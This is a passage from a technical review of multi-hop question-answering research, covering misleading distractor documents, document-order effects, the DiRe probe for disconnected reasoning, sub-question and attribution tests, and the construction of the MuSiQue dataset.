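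Retraining with a smaller share of altered questions reduced the problem. The baseline scored 43.0% on the original questions and 41.9% on the altered ones, up from 42.5% and 29.9%. Misleading documents made by a different method would better test whether retraining has taught a model to reason.

### Complete false chains

In Jiang and Bansal's tests, nothing in the other documents leads to a false document. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead built pairs of documents that form a complete chain to a wrong answer. They started from HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two sub-questions. One question is how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Its sub-questions are which arena the team played in and how many people that arena holds.

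The procedure runs as follows:

1. Grammatical rules identify what the sub-question asks for, here the arena, and leave it unchanged.
2. The rules find a detail that modifies something else in the sub-question, here the word "home".
3. A language model replaces the detail. GPT-4 supplies another name of the same type if the detail is a name. Otherwise RoBERTa suggests ordinary words, and numerical limits reject replacements that are too similar to the original or too unlikely in the sentence. "Home" becomes "playoff".
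4. GPT-4 invents an answer to the altered sub-question, inserts it into the second sub-question and invents an answer to that too. It then writes a paragraph for each.

In one false paragraph, the Maineiacs play their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena 4,500 seats. In the real paragraphs, the team plays its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. To reject the false chain, a model has to detect that the question is about home games. The example is imperfect because a team plays some of its playoff games at home, but only the real text mentions home games.

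Bhuiya and colleagues checked the false paragraphs for contradictions. They read 100 examples with altered names and found none. They also read all 132 examples with other altered details and discarded the 13 that had contradictions. The false paragraphs averaged 81 words, compared with 96 for the originals, so extra length can't explain a fall in scores.

They also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. Their average accuracy was 70.6%. Their combined score was 84.6%, with full credit when more than three people answered correctly and half credit in some closer cases. In five of the questions, at least 40% of the participants saw a contradiction, but the researchers agreed that there was one in only one case. They conclude that the false paragraphs are no problem for people. This is too strong, because nobody answered the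 same questions without them, and with an average accuracy of 70.6%, the false paragraphs may have misled people too.

The models were mostly language models that had not been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The exception was Longformer, which had. Each false paragraph replaced a distractor, and the two necessary paragraphs stayed. F1 scores before and after the change were:

| Model | Two false paragraphs | Four false paragraphs |
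|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6% → 36.5% | 40.9% → 26.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 43.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1% → 53.9% | 72.7% → 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6% → 56.0% | 78.5% → 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1% → 79.9% | 91.1% → 77.0% |
| Longformer | 81.0% → 66.1% | 85.1% → 50.7% |

Four false paragraphs cut GPT-3.5's score from 78.5% to 43.1%, the relative loss behind the paper's headline figure of up to 45%. GPT-4 lost much less, even though it had written the paragraphs, but Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 questions. More elaborate prompts helped little. In one setting, sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer reduced Llama-2-13B's loss from 19.4 to 16.2 points. These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

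### Word matching and false chains

Jiang and Bansal's documents did not lower the same language models' scores. On 2,000 altered questions, Mixtral stayed at 58.0% F1, Llama-2-13B rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, and Llama-2-70B rose from 53.9% to 54.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models can handle misleading documents that rely on simple word matching but have trouble with plausible but false chains of reasoning.

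In one test of this, they compared false paragraphs that formed connected pairs with unconnected ones taken from different pairs. The connected pairs lowered scores more for Llama-2-13B (15.2 points against 7.0), Mixtral (21.1 against 17.0) and Llama-2-70B (15.6 against 12.8). The exception was GPT-3.5, whose score fell slightly more with the unconnected paragraphs.

In another comparison, all the false paragraphs answered the second sub-question, so they resembled the text containing the answer but did not form a chain. The performance of all four language models fell less than it did with the usual mixture of false paragraphs, while Longformer's fell more. This fits the idea that models trained on HotpotQA rely more on word matching.

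However, these paragraphs, the closest equivalent to Jiang and Bansal's documents, still lowered the language models' scores by between 7.7 and 16.1 points. The lack of a chain therefore can't fully explain why the older documents had no effect. The older documents may have been easy to dismiss because their content was odd, whereas GPT-4 wrote fluent paragraphs that differed from the question in one small detail.

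Falling for a complete false chain is also weak evidence of a shortcut. A model that answers 4,500 may have found the playoff arena in one paragraph and its capacity in another, taking both steps but missing the difference between "home" and "playoff". This is a reading error, but a different one from skipping the first step.

### Sub-questions and missing paragraphs

Bhuiya and colleagues ran two further tests that check more directly for skipped steps. They put 1,000 HotpotQA questions, along with each question's two sub-questions, to Llama-2-13B and counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%.

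| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Full question and both sub-questions correct | 41.4% |
| Full question correct, at least one sub-question wrong | 10.7% |
| Full question wrong, both sub-questions correct | 25.0% |

About a fifth of the model's correct answers to full questions came with a wrong answer to a sub-question. For earlier models fine-tuned on HotpotQA, the figure was close to half. Some of these cases may be shortcuts, but a correct answer to a sub-question can also be worded too differently from the reference answer to pass the 50% threshold. In the 25% in the last row, the model answered each sub-question correctly but got the full question wrong.

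The other test, based on the DiRe probe, removes the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity, which is supposed to be needed to answer the question. Llama-2-13B still got 44.2% F1, compared with 68.7% on a set of unaltered questions, though it may have filled in some of the missing steps with facts remembered from its training.

### False chains and newer models

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on invented facts combined with false chains. Its questions come from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions take two to four hops. A language model replaced the answer to each hop with an invented one and rewrote the paragraphs to match. For a four-hop question, it then wrote four false chains, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different hop and leads to wrong answers of the right type.

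Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B took the test in stages, with these exact-match scores:

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary paragraphs, real facts | 34.96% | 59.08% |
| Necessary paragraphs, invented facts | 24.77% | 50.86% |
| Invented facts and false chains | 19.30% | 47.74% |
| No text | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The false chains lowered scores less than the invented facts did. But Gemini's 47.74% is probably an error, because the paper's main results give 44.27%. Its scores for two, three and four hops are 44.89%, 45.13% and 40.74%, and no average of these can reach 47.74%. If 44.27% is correct, the false chains reduced Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

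Even this loss may not come entirely from the false chains. The earlier stages supply only the necessary paragraphs, so the final stage is also the first where the model must find the relevant text among other documents. Adding the same number of harmless paragraphs instead would show how much of the loss comes from this search alone.

GPT-4o scored 39.59% on the full test, compared with 47.66% on MuSiQue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.25%, compared with 54.86%. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026.

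### Moving and reordering the evidence

Reordering documents can also change scores, even without adding misleading ones. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, rearranged the documents for 2,417 MuSiQue questions. Most current language models process text from left to right, without access to later documents. If the document for the second hop comes first, the model processes it before reaching the bridge entity.

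The order of the necessary documents nevertheless made little difference to models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, scored 28.6%. Its score rose by 0.7 points when the documents were in the order of the hops and fell by 1.8 when they were in reverse order. After fine-tuning on MuSiQue, it scored 58.1%, with a gain of 1.4 points from the hop order and a loss of 2.4 from the reverse. The smallest fine-tuned model, with half a billion parameters, was more sensitive to order, gaining 3.7 points and losing 4.3.

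Shuffling all the documents had a larger effect. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 20 random orders of each question's documents and ranked the orders by how strongly the model's attention concentrated on one document. Accuracy was nearly twice as high for the top-ranked orders as for the bottom-ranked. A model's success on a question can thus depend heavily on the order of the documents, which is irrelevant to the reasoning required.

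Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy generally fell as they put more irrelevant documents between the necessary ones. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) concluded instead, in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, that the absolute position of the necessary documents matters and the distance between them hardly does. They divided 18 documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moved the two necessary documents within and between these parts. On MuSiQue, average accuracy differed by 8.3 points between parts but by only 1.9 within them.

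The two results may be compatible. Huang and colleagues kept the last necessary document at the end, so increasing the distance also pushed the earlier ones towards the middle, where language models often overlook information.

When the necessary documents are in different parts of the text, accuracy depends mostly on the worse position. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both documents at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle and 21.5% with one in each. Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when those documents were at the end of the text. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, although the instruction also meant that the models did not have to consider the other 16 documents.

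Qwen3-8B did much better when it reasoned at length before answering. In this mode, it did at least as well with 16 irrelevant documents as with none, and instructions that pointed to the wrong documents had little effect. Longer reasoning might also help models reject false chains, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and their largest model had only 32 billion parameters.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that shortcuts remain in MuSiQue. They removed the document for the first hop and looked separately at questions for which Qwen2.5-7B could not supply the missing fact on its own. On two-hop questions, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.2%. On three-hop questions it fell only from 57.7% to 54.4%, and on four-hop questions it rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.2%. The model could apparently skip the first hop in most of the longer questions, so a question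 with more hops doesn't necessarily require more reasoning.

### Interpreting a fall in accuracy

Adding misleading documents can lower a model's accuracy for at least three reasons. The model may have been using the shortcut all along. It may have followed the intended chain before but become confused by the new text. Or the added documents may have moved the evidence to a place where the model tends to miss it. Researchers can check for the last two by adding harmless documents of the same length in the same positions.

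The wrong answers can also help show whether a model relied on the shortcut, since a model that did should often give the planted answer. The 96.3% overlap in Jiang and Bansal's experiment fits this, although some of the overlapping answers were long spans that ran across several documents. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, only 51.1% of the wrong answers were the planted one. If that count includes questions the models would have missed anyway, the planted answer's share of the new errors is higher. Otherwise, about half of the new errors look more like confusion. Even giving the planted answer doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut, since it might follow the right chain until a closer match to the question's words distracts it.

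A score that doesn't fall is even weaker evidence of how a model reasons. The language models that ignored Jiang and Bansal's documents were still misled by those GPT-4 wrote, so passing one test doesn't mean that a model reasons as intended.

The problem is more extreme in WikiHop, where the no-context baseline answers most questions without reading any documents and so would lose no accuracy on any test of this kind. No published test appears to add misleading documents to WikiHop. Jiang and colleagues, whose paper shares its first and last authors with the HotpotQA study, tested their model on WikiHop and masked MedHop in the same year, but did not add documents to either. Such a test would be most informative on masked WikiHop, where a model can't choose an answer by recognising a name. For example, a false document might describe another city as the most populous in MASK12, which stands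 for Pakistan. A model that had connected the Hanging Gardens to Mumbai should not change its answer.

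## Tests of whether a given model connects its evidence

Misleading documents may confuse a model that reasons as intended, so researchers have looked for other ways to test how a model gets its answers. One is to remove a supporting document from the input of a model already trained with all the supporting documents. Unlike a partial-input test, this doesn't involve training a new model, so it gives better evidence of whether the original model uses a shortcut.

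### Disconnected reasoning and the DiRe probe

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question asking which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The model is meant to take the year from the first paragraph and use it to find the second. But only one of the supplied paragraphs mentions a country becoming independent, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also find the Cold War paragraph separately, by looking for the words "Cold War". It would then have the right answer and both supporting facts without using either fact to find the other.

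Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. Let *C* be the supplied paragraphs and *F* the supporting facts among them. A model meets their condition for disconnected reasoning if *F* can be split into two non-empty parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, such that

the output for *C* without *F*₁ and the output for *C* without *F*₂ can be trivially combined into the right output.

The trivial combination keeps whichever of the two answers the model is more confident in and merges the two lists of supporting facts.

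The DiRe probe (short for "disconnected reasoning") applies this condition to a trained model. With two supporting paragraphs, it works as follows:

1. Give the model all the paragraphs and score its answer.
2. Remove the first supporting paragraph and record the model's answer and confidence.
3. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and record the answer and confidence again.
4. Keep the more confident of the two answers from steps 2 and 3, and score it.
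5. Credit disconnected reasoning with the lower of the scores from steps 1 and 4.

Averaged over all questions, the part of a model's score that comes from disconnected reasoning is therefore

*d* = average of min(F1 with the full input, F1 of the answer kept in step 4).

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest of the model's score to combining facts. Because of the minimum, a model gets no credit for a question it answers correctly only when a paragraph is missing.

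Here are three hypothetical models with invented confidence scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paragraphs | India | India | Korea |
| Without the Cold War paragraph | India (0.81) | India (0.40) | India (0.62) |
| Without the India paragraph | Korea (0.34) | Korea (0.55) | Korea (0.30) |
| Answer kept | India | Korea | India |
| Credit for disconnected reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
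| Credit for combining facts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe counts Model A's correct answer as disconnected and gives Model C no credit because it was wrong with the full input. Model B shows a weakness of the probe. It also answers "India" without the Cold War paragraph, but it is more confident in its wrong answer, so the probe counts its success on the full input as combining facts. The probe can also make the opposite error. On a yes-or-no question, a model with a paragraph missing may guess right, and the probe then counts the guess as disconnected reasoning.

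With more than two supporting facts, researchers have to try every way of splitting them into two parts. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split *n* facts, so three facts have three splits and four facts have seven. A model that succeeds on any split counts as reasoning disconnectedly, because it may have connected two of three facts, for example, without using their link to the third.

### Results on HotpotQA

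Trivedi and colleagues compared XLNet, a pretrained language model that can read all ten HotpotQA paragraphs together, with their own version of the much simpler baseline released with the dataset. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9 and the baseline's was 60.2. By the probe's estimate, only 17.5 of XLNet's points came from combining facts, roughly the same as for the baseline, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning. On a stricter score that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead, but the part attributed to combining facts was only 3 points higher.

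XLNet might have done badly in steps 2 and 3 only because it had never seen inputs with a paragraph missing. To check, Trivedi and colleagues also trained it briefly on 1% or 5% of the shortened inputs, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine facts. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the ordinary task.

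The single-paragraph version reached 67.4 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA, 4.5 points less than the full model. That gap is much smaller than the 17.5 points attributed to combining facts. One explanation is that the full model combines facts on some questions that a single paragraph can answer. If so, the gap understates how often the full model connects its evidence.

Trivedi and colleagues also used the probe to measure how much disconnected reasoning HotpotQA as a whole allows. They trained XLNet entirely on the shortened inputs, and it got an answer F1 of 59.8. The single-paragraph version does better, so this score is too low to be the upper estimate they treat it as.

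Models can also identify the supporting paragraphs without connecting them. XLNet trained on the shortened inputs reached 91.2 F1 on this task and 75.7 F1 on identifying supporting sentences. Many HotpotQA papers report scores for supporting facts as well as answers, but a model could score high on both while finding each fact separately.

### The sufficiency test

If a model doesn't use the Cold War paragraph to find the one on India, removing the Cold War paragraph shouldn't change its answer, but a model that connects the two should detect that something is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to build a harder version of HotpotQA, which they call a contrastive support sufficiency test. Each question comes with three sets of paragraphs, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. The complete set omits one distractor so that all three have the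 same number of paragraphs.

The model has to label each of the three sets as sufficient or insufficient. If it gets any label wrong, it scores zero for the question, so always choosing "sufficient" earns nothing. If it gets all three right, it receives its usual score on the complete set. In the example, another paragraph mentions a war that began in 1950. A model that doesn't connect its evidence might take this as its second fact and call the evidence sufficient, without noticing that 1950 doesn't match the year of India's independence.

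A model could still pass by checking separately for each supporting paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues measured how well this works by training XLNet on sets that contained only one supporting paragraph or neither. The model had to recognise which kind of set it had and give the answer where possible. Its disconnected score was 40.7 F1, compared with 59.8 on the original task. When the model also had to mark the supporting sentences, its disconnected score was 36. The equivalent score was 47 on a version of HotpotQA with Jiang and Bansal's false documents, and 33 when Trivedi and colleagues combined the two methods.

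Requiring several correct outputs at once could lower scores by itself. To test this, the researchers made three copies of each question, removing only a distractor from each copy, and required XLNet to be right on all three. Its score barely fell, so this requirement doesn't explain why models score lower on the new test.

Still, a disconnected score of 40.7 is high. The single-paragraph version of XLNet got 44.1 F1 on the sufficiency test by calling a set sufficient whenever it selected more than one supporting paragraph. That is 23 points below its score on ordinary HotpotQA, but the score would be zero if the test required models to connect paragraphs.

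The test also assumes that neither supporting paragraph is enough alone. When Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check 115 questions, a distractor could replace a missing supporting paragraph in only two. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Min and colleagues that about a third of bridge questions need only one paragraph. The crowd workers may have wanted the text to confirm every detail in the question. Someone who thinks one sentence is enough to identify the founder of Kaiser Ventures would call an "insufficient" set sufficient and score zero, even though that judgement is defensible.

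### Facts that the model already knows

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the Cold War began in 1947. Without the Cold War paragraph, it can still combine that date with the text on India. The probe then counts its answer as disconnected, even though the model connected the two facts as intended. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to such a model. They reply that the sufficiency test reduces the problem, because a model that connects information has an advantage in judging whether the supplied text is complete.

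The reply seems only partly right. To pass, a model has to distinguish information in the text it was given from information it learned in training, which is a different skill from combining facts. The reply also doesn't apply to the 17.5-point estimate, which comes from the ordinary probe. The problem is more serious for current language models, which have far more stored knowledge than XLNet. A high DiRe score for one of them could mainly reflect stored knowledge of Wikipedia.

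### What the probe needs, and whether WikiHop has it

The probe needs labels for all the supporting facts, and each fact must be removable without damaging the rest of the text. It also needs confidence scores that are comparable between two inputs. Tasks other than question answering can also meet these requirements. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the probe to models that check claims against a document, using a dataset that lists the smallest sets of sentences sufficient to judge each claim.

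Confidence scores are easy to get for WikiHop, because many models already score every candidate. The problem is that WikiHop's files don't label the documents on the path to each answer, although Welbl and colleagues knew which ones they were.

A researcher could try to rebuild the paths by following names from one document to another, but the documents on a path aren't always the evidence for the answer. In the query about Raik Dittrich's sport, the first document already describes him as a "biathlete", so removing the second would not show whether a model can connect documents. A model that picks candidates by name would also count as reasoning disconnectedly, whichever document is missing. The probe, like a test with misleading documents, would therefore be more informative on the masked version.

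### Asking the sub-questions separately

Another way to test a model is to ask it about each step. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions each. A program proposed the splits and the intermediate answers, and people corrected them and removed questions that didn't need multi-hop reasoning or had wrong answers.

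One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked to name the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. When the second sub-question named *End of Days*, the model answered 1999 again. It may have found the year by looking for the band's name, which appears near the year in the text.

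Tang and colleagues tested the graph models DFGN and CogQA, as well as DecompRC, which splits questions into parts itself. Of the full questions that each model answered correctly, it missed at least one sub-question on 49.8% to 60.4%. But this required an exact match, so "1986 to 2013" was wrong if the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". With a looser rule that accepts most such variants, the range is 38% to 49%. Broken down by sub-question, the looser results are:

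| Share of correctly answered full questions | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| Only the first wrong | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Only the second wrong | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Missing the first sub-question suggests that a model skipped that step. A shortcut is a weaker explanation when a model misses only the second sub-question, which has the same answer as the full question and is easier because it names the bridge entity. The new wording probably caused these failures, and it may have caused some of the failures on the first sub-question too.

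Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, give another reason for caution. They discarded every question that the models in their study could answer with either necessary document missing, then repeated the test on Gemma-3-27B, a more recent language model, supplying just the two necessary documents. Of the remaining English questions that Gemma answered correctly, it missed only the first sub-question on 7%, only the second on 2% and both on 3%. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it missed only the first on 33%.

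Because of the filter, these failures are unlikely to come from a shortcut that ignores the first document. Meng and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the right answer changed when they deleted words from each document. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had missed the first sub-question than when it had answered both correctly. Some effect was expected because the filter keeps only questions for which the first document matters. But the result shows that a model can use a document even if it gives the wrong answer when asked directly for the linking fact. In some cases, Gemma may also have identified the right entity but named it in the wrong language.

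The opposite failure, in which a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the full question wrong, is also common. It accounted for 14% of Gemma's wrong answers to English questions with English documents. Across languages, asking the sub-questions first and including the model's answers in the final prompt raised average F1 on such cases from 7.16% to 39.77%. The model could apparently find both facts but not combine them.

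### Step-by-step labels for newer models

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides 967 four-step questions with a checked answer for every step. One question asks for a political party in the country where the author of *Candida* held citizenship. The party was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The solver has to identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate that *n* is 35, and find that Fine Gael was founded in 1933.

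The questions have four answer options. For the individual steps, Gu and colleagues gave the models the correct answers to earlier steps. Accuracy was as follows, with and without instructions to reason step by step:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
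| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |

Newer models have replaced these. Gu and colleagues give 73.1% as the level leading models reach, but their full results include 76.95% for the older Claude Opus 4.1.

Without written reasoning, models got only about 60% of the full questions right even when they answered all four steps correctly. Reasoning step by step added 21.9 points in these cases, but nothing when the models had missed three of the steps. Written reasoning seems to help models combine facts they know, but not compensate for missing ones.

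Gu and colleagues' comparison gives only limited support to their claim that accuracy on the fourth step is low because composing several facts is difficult. Without written reasoning, the average error rate on that step was 28.3% when models had the correct earlier answers and 33.0% when they had to rely on their own. Earlier mistakes therefore added only 4.7 points, and most of the difficulty was in the last step itself, which may just require a more obscure fact.

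Omanic's published prompts include no documents, so a model that misses a step may not know the fact. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested reading by giving nine models paragraphs and sub-questions from MuSiQue. The models had to answer each sub-question, cite the paragraphs they used and state which steps depend on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99.1% F1 on the dependencies, 88.2% on the evidence and 69.7% on the answers. GPT-5 scored 98.1%, 85.3% and 46.8% on the same measures.

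These models were much better at laying out the steps than at answering them, although the answer scores may partly reflect wording rather than reading ability. GPT-5 scored lower than the small Qwen3-8B, which scored 50.4%, but is unlikely to be worse at reading comprehension.

When Llama-3.1-70B had all the sub-questions and their answers and only had to connect them, 19.2% of its plans replaced an intermediate link with a shortcut, often directly to the final question. Liu and colleagues point out that a plan is text the model writes, not a record of its hidden reasoning. A model could therefore write a perfect plan and still reach its answer another way.

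### Tracing an answer to words in the input

Attribution methods offer evidence about a model's hidden reasoning by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, show that this evidence can be misleading. They asked a RoBERTa model trained on HotpotQA whether two films were both documentaries, and it correctly answered yes. Two common attribution methods highlighted the word "documentary" in both descriptions, which suggests that the model had compared them. But when the researchers changed one or both words to "romance", the model still answered yes every time.

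Ye and colleagues propose scoring pairs of words instead. In a transformer, each layer has attention weights that control how much information passes between words. If *A*ᵢ holds the weights of layer *i* and *F* is the model's output for its answer, the attribution is

*A*ᵢ ⊙ ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(α*A*ᵢ) / ∂*A*ᵢ] dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. As α rises from 0 to 1, the links in that layer go from switched off to full strength, and the integral adds up their effect on the answer. The other layers work normally. Adding the results from all layers gives a score for each pair of words.

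For the question about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, the strongest link was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador". This suggests the model wasn't using the film. Ye and colleagues then added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and the model's answer changed to "United States secretary".

They tested attributions more widely on 50 yes-or-no questions and 50 bridge questions. For each, they used the attribution for the original question to predict whether the model would change its answer on altered versions. The predictions were right this often:

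| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common outcome | 52% | 56% |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 66% |
| Best method that scores single words | 72% | 76% |
| Word pairs, layer by layer | 84% | 78% |

Word pairs clearly helped on yes-or-no questions, but on bridge questions they beat single words by only one question out of 50. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's cut-off to give the best result on the same questions. The first row implies that on roughly half of the yes-or-no questions, the model never changed its answer when the facts changed, and that added sentences misled it on roughly half of the bridge questions.

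Attributions also missed some influences altogether. Reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and none of the methods could indicate this in advance.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, traced answers to two-hop MuSiQue questions in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, one passage identified the bridge entity and another contained the answer. They measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer to an alternative, in nats, a logarithmic unit. Removing the bridge passage lowered this preference by 1.1 to 2.0 nats, and removing the answer passage lowered it by 4.5 to 5.8.

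In another experiment, they kept both passages but weakened the information that the model drew directly from one of them when choosing its answer. This lowered the preference by 3.4 to 4.7 nats for the answer passage, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 for the bridge passage. A model that reasons as intended could produce this pattern by using the bridge passage earlier, to work out which part of the answer passage matters. A model that ignored the bridge passage would also show almost no direct effect, but removing the passage should not lower its preference. Removal did lower the preference in all three models, so they made some use of the bridge passage.

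## Datasets and training methods designed to prevent shortcuts

If shortcuts explain the high scores on HotpotQA, removing them should lower the scores of models that cannot combine facts more than the scores of models that can. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known attempt to build a dataset without shortcuts.

### Why longer questions can favour shortcuts

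Their argument concerns a model that answers each step of a question correctly with probability *p* if it has the answers to the earlier steps. Without those answers, it succeeds with a lower probability *r*. If the steps are independent, working through all *k* of them gives the right final answer with probability *p*ᵏ at most. Skipping straight to the last step succeeds with probability up to *r*, however many steps come before it. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6:

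| Hops | Taking every step | Skipping to the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

A model that reasons through every hop can be slightly more accurate than one that skips hops on two-hop questions, but less accurate on three-hop questions. Adding hops therefore makes skipping more attractive, unless the designers also reduce *r*, the probability that a shortcut gives the right answer. Trivedi and colleagues aim for *r* < *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the probability of answering a single hop correctly and *k* is the number of hops, so that training favours models that take every step.

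Even then, a model can gain by using both methods. If it can tell when its first step has failed and then falls back on the shortcut, its accuracy at two hops would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. The shortcut adds 12 percentage points, so only a low *r* removes the incentive to learn it.

A *p* of 0.8 is realistic for a small model in 2026. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer the sub-questions of MuSiQue questions in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question. In the first round, which used two-hop questions, the final answer was right 65% of the time, which implies about 81% accuracy per step if both steps are equally hard. The 2-billion-parameter version was right 45% of the time, or about 67% per step.

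### The MuSiQue condition

One HotpotQA question asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader should first identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so *r* is high.

To exclude such questions, Trivedi and colleagues treat a question as a graph of sub-questions *q*ᵢ with answers *a*ᵢ. An arrow runs from *q*ⱼ to *q*ᵢ if *q*ᵢ mentions the answer *a*ⱼ. Let *q*ᵢ∖*a*ⱼ be the sub-question with that mention masked, *C* the supplied paragraphs and *M* a strong trained model. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if

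*M*(*q*ᵢ∖*a*ⱼ; *C*) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every arrow from *q*ⱼ to *q*ᵢ, and

*M*(*q*ᵢ; ∅) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every sub-question *q*ᵢ.

The model must get each sub-question wrong when an earlier answer is masked in it, and also when the paragraphs are withheld. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" breaks down into "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Masking the name leaves "Who succeeded ___?" The question passes if the model cannot pick out Pohamba from the paragraphs using the masked question alone, and cannot answer either sub-question without the paragraphs.

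### The pipeline

MuSiQue starts from single-hop questions in five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. The pipeline then works as follows:

1. **Clean.** A program discards questions for which five trained models all score zero, because the recorded answer is probably wrong.
2. **Pair.** It looks for pairs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. Three automatic checks confirm that both names refer to the same thing.
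3. **Filter.** Two Longformer models try the first question of each pair without any text. They also try the second question with the linking name masked, given its paragraph and nine distractors. The program drops questions that they answer too well.
4. **Combine.** It joins the remaining pairs into questions with two to four hops.
5. **Split.** It divides the data so that no training question shares a sub-question, a sub-question's answer or a supporting paragraph with a development or test question.
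6. **Add distractors.** It brings each question up to 20 paragraphs by searching for the words of the sub-questions, without the intermediate answers. It searches only paragraphs that support other single-hop questions.
7. **Write.** Crowd workers turn each set of sub-questions into one question. They rejected about 8% of the links between names.
8. **Add unanswerable twins.** The program copies each question and chooses paragraphs that never mention the answer to one of its sub-questions.

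The result is 24,814 answerable questions. MuSiQue-Full, the version with the twins, has twice as many.

The filter is looser than the condition. It keeps a masked second question if the models' average F1 is at most 0.25, or if it is at most 0.75 and the models do not reliably find the supporting paragraph. It does not test whether models can answer second questions without any text. Even so, only 26.5% of the second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first ones. Models could evidently answer most ordinary second questions fairly well without the name that links them to the first.

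### Scores on three datasets

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions generated from templates. They trained the models on about 20,000 questions from each and measured answer F1:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that selects several paragraphs | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |
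| Model that selects one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score (disconnected reasoning) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

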